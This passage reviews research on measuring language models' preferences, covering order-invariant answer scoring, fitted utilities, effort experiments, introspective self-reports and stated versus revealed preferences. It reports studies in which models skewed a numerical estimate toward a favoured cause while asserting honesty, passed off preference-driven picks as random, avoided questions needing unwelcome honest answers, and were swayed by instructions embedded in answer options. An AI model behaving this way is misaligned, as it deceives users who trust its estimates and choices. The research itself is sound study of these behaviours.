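Teng and colleagues compared most of these methods on 2,521 questions with 2 to 20 options. The questions included sorting bank customers' messages by topic, choosing software tools and picking the next element to click on a web page. Apart from Set-Based Prompting, every method in the table involved training on the same 9,100 questions. Each cell gives the percentage for Gemma 4 12B first and Qwen3-8B second:

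| Method | Right in the original order | Right in both orders | Answers changed by one shuffle | Probability moved by an added option | Questions open to steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, trained on shuffled orders | 80.4 / 77.9 | 77.8 / 74.3 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 3.8 / 4.0 | 11.7 / 11.6 |
| The same, averaged over rotations | 81.0 / 77.9 | 80.5 / 76.6 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 1.9 / 1.7 | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| Letters, sorted options | 81.1 / 78.7 | 78.1 / 74.4 | 0 / 0 | 3.4 / 3.5 | 7.6 / 6.2 |
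| Set-Based Prompting | 48.1 / 50.9 | 48.1 / 50.9 | 0 / 0 | 9.8 / 9.2 | 34.1 / 28.6 |
| Set-LLM | 75.5 / 72.1 | 75.5 / 72.1 | 0 / 0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 11.2 / 15.7 |
| Prism-1 | 79.5 / 78.0 | 79.5 / 78.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

For sorted options, "both orders" means A to Z and Z to A. The fifth column shows how much probability moves among the original options when one irrelevant option is added to the list. The last column shows how often someone trying ten different irrelevant options would find one that changes the answer from one original option to another. For letters with unsorted options, each of the ten could be tried in three places in the list, which makes it easier to change the answer than in the sorted and set-based tests.

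Prism-1 scores within one point of trained letter prompting when the options are in their original order. When an answer has to be right in both orders, Prism-1 is ahead by 1.7 points on Gemma and 3.7 on Qwen. Rotation averaging does about as well as Prism-1 on that measure, but it needs up to 20 passes per question, and added options still affect its results.

The shifts probably look smaller in probability than they would in log odds. If an option falls from 98% to 95%, its probability drops by only 3 points, but its log odds drop by almost 1. Models are often that confident on questions with right answers, so an average shift of 4 points could hide large errors in utilities inferred from the odds.

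In one part of the test, the model had to say which of two headlines had attracted more clicks, which resembles choosing between two options of similar merit. Trained letter prompting beat Prism-1 by 11 points on Gemma and 6 on Qwen in the original order, but this lead disappeared in the swapped order. Swapping the headlines changed 22% of trained letter prompting's answers with Gemma and 30% with Qwen, several times the 7% average. This suggests that the average understates how often order would change a model's answers about preferences.

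Teng and colleagues also added options that contained instructions, such as a note claiming that a particular wrong option was correct. In the worst case, this moved 23% of Gemma's answers and 10% of Qwen's to the named option under letter prompting. Under Set-Based Prompting, the figures were 55% and 31%, even though option order does not affect that method's answers. Prism-1's answers never moved to the named option, because the text of one option cannot affect another's score. An instruction in the shared context could still affect every score.

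Prism-1 takes little compute to run. With 20 banking topics as options, it processed 221 tokens per question, compared with 282 for letter prompting and 322 for Set-LLM, and it took about the same time as letter prompting. Adding an option later requires only one more block. However, Prism-1 needs fine-tuning, which took 50 to 85 minutes on one high-end processor. Without fine-tuning, it answered only about 30% of the validation questions correctly.

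It may also transfer less well to new kinds of questions. On the one question set without training data, it scored 3.6 points below trained letter prompting with Gemma and 4.1 points below with Qwen. That set has only 139 questions, so the gap is five or six answers, and it was statistically significant in one of six training runs. Letter prompting may have an advantage there because the developers had already trained both models to answer with letters.

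Having the model read each option alone works poorly when an option's meaning depends on the others. For example, the model can't determine whether "none of the above" is correct without seeing the other options. Someone also still has to merge near-duplicate options beforehand.

### Isolated scores and a target utility

Teng and colleagues trained Prism-1 to maximize the probability of the right answer. For a choice between portfolios, this would have the same drawback as training on the best answer, because it would push the probability of choosing the better portfolio towards 1 regardless of the utility difference.

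The same architecture could be trained on utilities instead of the question about correctness. The target for each option's score would be κ times its utility, plus any constant shared by all options. With β at 0.0155 and κ at 1, the two portfolios from the beginning would score 3.57 and 3.06. The log odds between them would then be the difference, about 0.5, on every list that contains both, in any order.

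Scoring each option separately would make every term in Buchanan and Foster's loss unnecessary except those that compare the model with the target utility. Two identical portfolios would have identical scores, so their log odds would be zero. Reversing the order of a pair or adding a third option wouldn't change the odds between the two. The options would have no letters, so no probability could go to unlisted ones. The product rule would also hold, because the score differences between A and B and between B and C add up to the difference between A and C.

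Scoring portfolios in isolation would also take less computation. The 170 portfolios in their grid form 14,365 pairs, which would take 28,730 prompts to test in both orders. Isolated scores for 170 blocks would determine the log odds of every pair, but an error in one portfolio's score would affect every pair that includes it.

A model built this way would pass most of the consistency tests no matter how little it had learned. Before fine-tuning, Prism-1 got most of its answers wrong but already satisfied order invariance and Luce's axiom. A researcher would therefore have to compare the model's scores with the target on portfolios and wordings left out of training, and test whether it gives a higher score to a portfolio that is better in every respect.

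## Whether fitted utilities predict anything beyond the choices

A utility function fitted to a model's answers can predict which option the model will pick from new pairs in the same format. People who rely on a model, or worry about it, usually also want to know whether ranking one outcome far above another affects the model's performance, its statements about itself and its behavior in tasks that don't look like a quiz.

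### Working harder for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models do better work when the work would bring about an outcome they rank highly. They first had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, choose between pairs of outcomes in four areas. Three areas concerned saving lives, with outcomes that varied in the number of lives and in the religion, animal species or country of those saved, and the fourth covered government policies. As in *Utility Engineering*, they presented each pair in both orders and used a Thurstone model to estimate utilities from the choices, separately for each language model and area.

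That gave 28 sets of utilities. On pairs left out of the fit, they predicted 94.4% of choices on average, and the worst set predicted 88.9%. Part of this accuracy comes from easy comparisons, because the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer within one religion, species or country. The policy comparisons include no easy pairs of this kind, but accuracy on them was still 92.1%.

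Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. For each comparison, the model wrote one piece for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, given no information about the outcomes, judged which piece was better. The judges compared 75 pairs for every combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 pairs in total.

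Pieces written for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. If the rankings motivated the models, these pieces should have won clearly more than half the time. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A result near 50% could also mean that the models can't vary the quality of their writing, or that the judges can't detect it. Zhou and Ackerman therefore made other changes to the prompts and had the same kind of panel judge the results. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version named first:

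| Versions compared | All tasks | Essays | Grant abstracts | Failure reports | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| Plea for a strong effort, no plea | 76.8 | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| "World-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful cause, no cause | 40.5 | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |
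| High-ranked outcome, children's hospital | 48.6 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 |

The plea for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could change their writing and the judges could detect the change. The last row also rules out the explanation that the models were already writing as well as they could, even for outcomes they ranked low. Its comparison prompt offered funding for a children's hospital, and adding the plea to that prompt had improved the writing considerably.

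These percentages exclude ties, which made up 54% of the main comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the 51.2% to about 50.6%.

Grant abstracts come closest to an exception. High-ranked outcomes won 53.8% of those comparisons, and the abstracts written for them were about five words longer, but neither difference is statistically reliable after allowing for the number of comparisons. The win rate was highest, at 57.3%, in the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, but it did not rise steadily across the smaller gaps. This check on gap size is weaker than it looks because the models made their original choices at temperature zero, where a slight preference and a strong one produce the same answer every time. The estimated size of a gap therefore depends on how the two outcomes fared against others.

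The result also held when the models reasoned before writing their essays, and in tasks with right answers. The models solved 57.7% of one set of programming problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked outcome at stake, and 57.3% with nothing at stake.

Zhou and Ackerman explain the gap by distinguishing evaluation from motivation. A forced choice shows how a model ranks outcomes when asked, and they argue that this ranking need not drive anything else the model does. They conclude that an alarming ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. They also suggest that models may lack the feelings that accompany desire in people.

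Another possible explanation is that developers train models to help users to a consistent standard. A model that had learned this well would write equally good essays for both outcomes even if it favoured one of them. The models wrote worse essays for harmful causes, which counts against this as a complete explanation. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so training could have produced this exception too. The experiment gives good evidence that the rankings had little or no effect on effort in these tasks, but it is less informative about why. It also did not include the most capable models of the time.

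### Tasks in which preferences did have an effect

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) looked for the influence of preferences on several kinds of behaviour, not just effort. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of influence. In one of its tests, a model estimates a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the user mentions a bet. A good cause receives a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause receives it otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one example, the good cause would receive the donation if the estimate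 was below 40 million. In its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then lowered the estimate to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly saying that it was honest.

Another test by Betley and colleagues is more relevant to fitted utilities because it measured preferences separately. They asked models about their preferences among human leisure activities. In a new conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. For the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, how often a model picked an activity was correlated with its stated preference for it, even when it had a tool it could have used to choose randomly. The models mostly presented these picks as random.

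In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This is the most direct counterexample to the gap between utilities and behaviour, but it is preliminary.

The two sets of results may be compatible. In the giraffe bet, any number below 40 million secures the donation, so a small bias in the arithmetic is enough. In the essay competition, a model would have to write better throughout, and the outcome would still depend on the judges. The bet also contrasts a good cause with a bad one, a distinction that developers train models to make. Many of the rankings in the essay experiment were finer, such as lives in one country against lives in another. Neither difference fully explains why the results diverge, since the essay experiment also included policies that the models ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion.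 Betley and colleagues caution that many of their effects are small and that they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

### Checking self-reports against installed weights

One could also ask a model what it prefers and compare the answer with its choices. Suppose it says it cares more about the size of a flat than the height of the ceilings, and its choices agree. The model may be describing how it decides, but since most people care more about size, it could also have learned the usual choices and the usual description from human writing, without any connection between the two.

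In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by installing preferences that nobody could guess. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on the choices of 100 fictional agents. One agent, Macbeth, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth took whichever flat had the higher weighted total, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 choices for each agent but not the weights.

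Because the researchers installed the weights, they know the target. They can fit weights to the model's new choices and compare them with the target to see whether the model learned the rule. They can then compare the fitted weights with the model's own description. If the fitted weights match the target and the description doesn't, the description is probably wrong, because a bad fit to the choices would be unlikely to match the target by accident. An ordinary model has no target, so a mismatch could come from an error in either the description or the fitted weights.

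The fitted weights correlated with the target at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. The models then reported their weights in separate conversations, where they couldn't look back at their choices, and these reports correlated with the fitted weights at 0.54 and 0.50. When asked the same questions, the original models, which had not learned the agents' preferences, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense explains little of the reports' accuracy.

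Training on correct reports for half of the agents raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75 in the two models. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people describing their own decisions is about 0.80. The same training also raised the correlation for 100 new agents for whom the models had no installed weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 in one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the other. Common sense may account for some of the accuracy on these new agents, because their weights were not random.

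Correlation does not depend on scale. If a model's choices followed weights of 100, −50 and 20, and it reported weights of 10, −5 and 2, the correlation would be perfect. These tests therefore check whether a model can state its trade-offs (the counterpart of β for portfolios), but they do not check κ.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau used the same set-up to study when accurate reports appear in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026). They trained Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters on 100 characters. Every size learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and target weights, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report its new preferences. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices ended up negative, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain.

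With better training settings, the largest model did learn to report, but long after it had learned to choose. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the target, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After three times as much training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example had asked for a report. Testing only the early version's choices would not have revealed that its reports were mostly wrong.

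Atkinson and colleagues then examined the models' layers, which process text one after another. The learned preferences seemed to be five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suspect that this lets the model's existing mechanisms for describing things use the preferences. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately, and its reports improved markedly.

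A report can be accurate for the wrong reason, so Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the report and the choice have a common cause inside the model. They trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each pair on one new character. In each pair, the add-on attached to the early version reported inaccurately, and the one attached to the later version reported accurately. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. The two groups overlap, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report has the right cause.

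Researchers disagree about how much such reports show. Earlier work had found that models trained to make risky choices describe themselves as risk-seeking, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes this to require access to the model's own internals. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set a higher standard. They hold that a model introspects only if it represents its internal states as internal states, which accurate answers alone can't establish. They point out that the model in Plunkett's experiment may have based its reports on stored knowledge about itself that it picked up in training, and Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility.

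A stored description is useful to someone who only wants to predict choices, as long as it is correct. It could become outdated if further training changed the choices but not the description.

### Comparing stated and revealed preferences

Most comparisons use preferences that nobody deliberately gave the model. *Alignment Revisited*, for example, might ask a model whether sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, then tell it that it controls a trolley heading for five people and ask whether to divert the trolley towards one person. Wang and colleagues object that the second question is as hypothetical as the first, since the model has no reason to think it really controls a trolley.

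In one set of experiments, 20 models had to carry out the task they chose. When choosing between two questions to answer, the models strongly avoided those where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. With other features equal, they would choose such a question an estimated 14% of the time. The models also chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. In economic experiments on people, real payoffs give participants a reason to answer truthfully. Here the only stake is the work itself, which gives a model that reason only if it already has preferences about work. Even so, the design shows that the choice a model states in the first line of its reply and the work that follows can be part of one decision.

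The measured gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on which answers the models can give, so a figure for the gap is hard to interpret unless the answer options are reported with it. Mahajan and colleagues found that the stated and revealed rankings agreed much better when models could answer "equal" or "depends" to the general questions, which filtered out comparisons where they had no clear preference. When the concrete dilemmas also allowed these answers, many models chose them almost every time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

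*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' one-off choices with their play in strategic games. The one-off questions were of a standard kind that economists and psychologists use to measure preferences but have validated only on people. The models' answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff than their moves in the games did. Every model's answers also implied a high weight on the environment, and that weight was substantially lower in the games. Concern about unequal payoffs was close to zero in both.

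When the outcome of a choice is uncertain, the choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) illustrates this with medical diagnosis. Suppose a model must declare a patient ill or healthy, and it declares the patient ill. If it gives illness a probability of 30%, the choice is rational only if missing an illness is at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives illness a probability of 60%, the choice is rational even when missing an illness is only 0.7 times as bad. Researchers who don't measure the model's beliefs can therefore mistake them for preferences. The portfolio experiments reduce this problem by stating the expected return and the risk in the prompt.

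### What counts as a preference

These results bear on a disagreement about what it takes to have a preference. On one view, a preference is just a stable pattern of choice. Wang and colleagues adopt this as a working definition, which lets them avoid the question of whether models are conscious. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses a similar method, judging whether an agent's choices fit together without assuming any particular process behind them. Buchanan and Foster add the condition that choices must meet the consistency requirements before anyone reads them as stable preferences.

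The case for this view is practical, since an investor can use a well-fitted utility function to predict which portfolio the model will choose and how often, regardless of how the model would describe itself. The claim that these preferences are stable is harder to defend. Rewording the portfolio question removed almost all of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion, and the models in the strategic games gave less weight to the environment than their answers to questions had implied. A defender can fairly reply that these models have narrower preferences than the researchers first thought, but then a claim about a model's preferences has to include the range of prompts over which it holds.

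Zhou and Ackerman want evidence of preferences beyond the choices themselves. What people want affects their effort and conversation as well as their choices, so knowing what someone wants helps predict what they will do in a new situation. A ranking that appears only when a researcher asks for it gives much less reason to fear that the model will pursue the top-ranked outcome while doing its work.

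People don't always meet this standard either. Their stated and revealed preferences also diverge, and they describe their own decision weights imperfectly. A translator may take equal care over texts for a charity she supports and one she dislikes without being indifferent between the two charities. It is more reasonable to require only the effects one would expect in the given setting. Even then, the essay experiment is a problem for interpreting fitted utilities as goals, because one might well expect a goal worth a thousand lives to lead to a slightly better essay.

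On the most sceptical view, forced choices mainly reflect the prompt. Mahajan and colleagues warn that such choices may reflect both genuine preferences and the question format. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 prompts that asked models to choose between items such as numbers, names and cities. How often a given preference decided the choice varied across prompts more than chance would explain, and the paper concludes that the prompt can activate or suppress a preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports related evidence in its title. If several hidden rankings predict a model's choices better than one does, no single utility function fully describes the model.

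Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, provide the best reply to the objection that the prompt determines a model's answers. They had nine open-weight models generate preferences about flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most probable answers stayed much the same when the wording, order or temperature changed, but different models given the same prompt differed considerably. However, Huang and Diggans studied models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and a model's predictions of other people's preferences may be more stable than any preferences of its own.

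High accuracy on held-out pairs is a weaker reply to the sceptical view, because the held-out pairs in the essay experiment used the same question format as the fitted pairs, and any influence of that format would have been the same in both. The sceptical view seems right about models such as Llama 3.1 8B, whose odds barely respond to the options, and about pairs where order decides the answer, whether or not we interpret that as indifference. It is harder to defend for a model that keeps the same trade-offs across several wordings.

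### The inference from training

Training has brought a model's odds very close to a target utility, which shows that the model can learn to follow a utility function when choosing. The method doesn't depend on what the model preferred beforehand. Buchanan and Foster moved copies of one model to two different values of β, and Plunkett and colleagues installed weights from a random number generator. If training succeeds about equally often whether or not the untrained model had a utility function, its success is no evidence that the model had one.

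The fictional agents also show that a model can learn a choice rule that has little to do with its own preferences. After training, GPT-4o could choose flats for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor, using a separate set of weights for each. This is more simply described as learning what each character would choose than as acquiring 100 sets of desires. The prompts for the portfolio-trained copies don't name a character, but those copies may also have learned how to answer for a certain kind of investor.

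The evidence so far is mixed on whether a trained rule affects other behaviour, and each case has to be tested separately. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) changed models' attitudes to risk by adding a vector to their internal activity while they ran. The change carried over from choices between gambles to judgements of how risky things are and to what the models wrote about risk. This method acts on whatever the model already uses to represent risk, so wide effects are unsurprising. Training on one-letter answers about portfolios could instead teach a narrower rule, such as a formula that the model applies only when a prompt contains two percentages. For example, Lu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to be self-interested, but it was often generous in a game it had not trained on.

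The two portfolio-trained copies would make a good test, because their utility functions give exact predictions for questions in other forms. For example, a researcher could describe a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and ask in an open question how much return would be worth giving up to reduce the standard deviation to 20%. The formula gives about 2.4 percentage points for the copy with a β of 0.0045 and about 0.05 for the copy with a β of 0.0001. The researcher could also ask each copy to divide a sum among several funds, or to write advice for a client, and check whether its answers imply the same β. If both copies gave the same answers as the untrained model, their training would have changed only how they choose between A and B.
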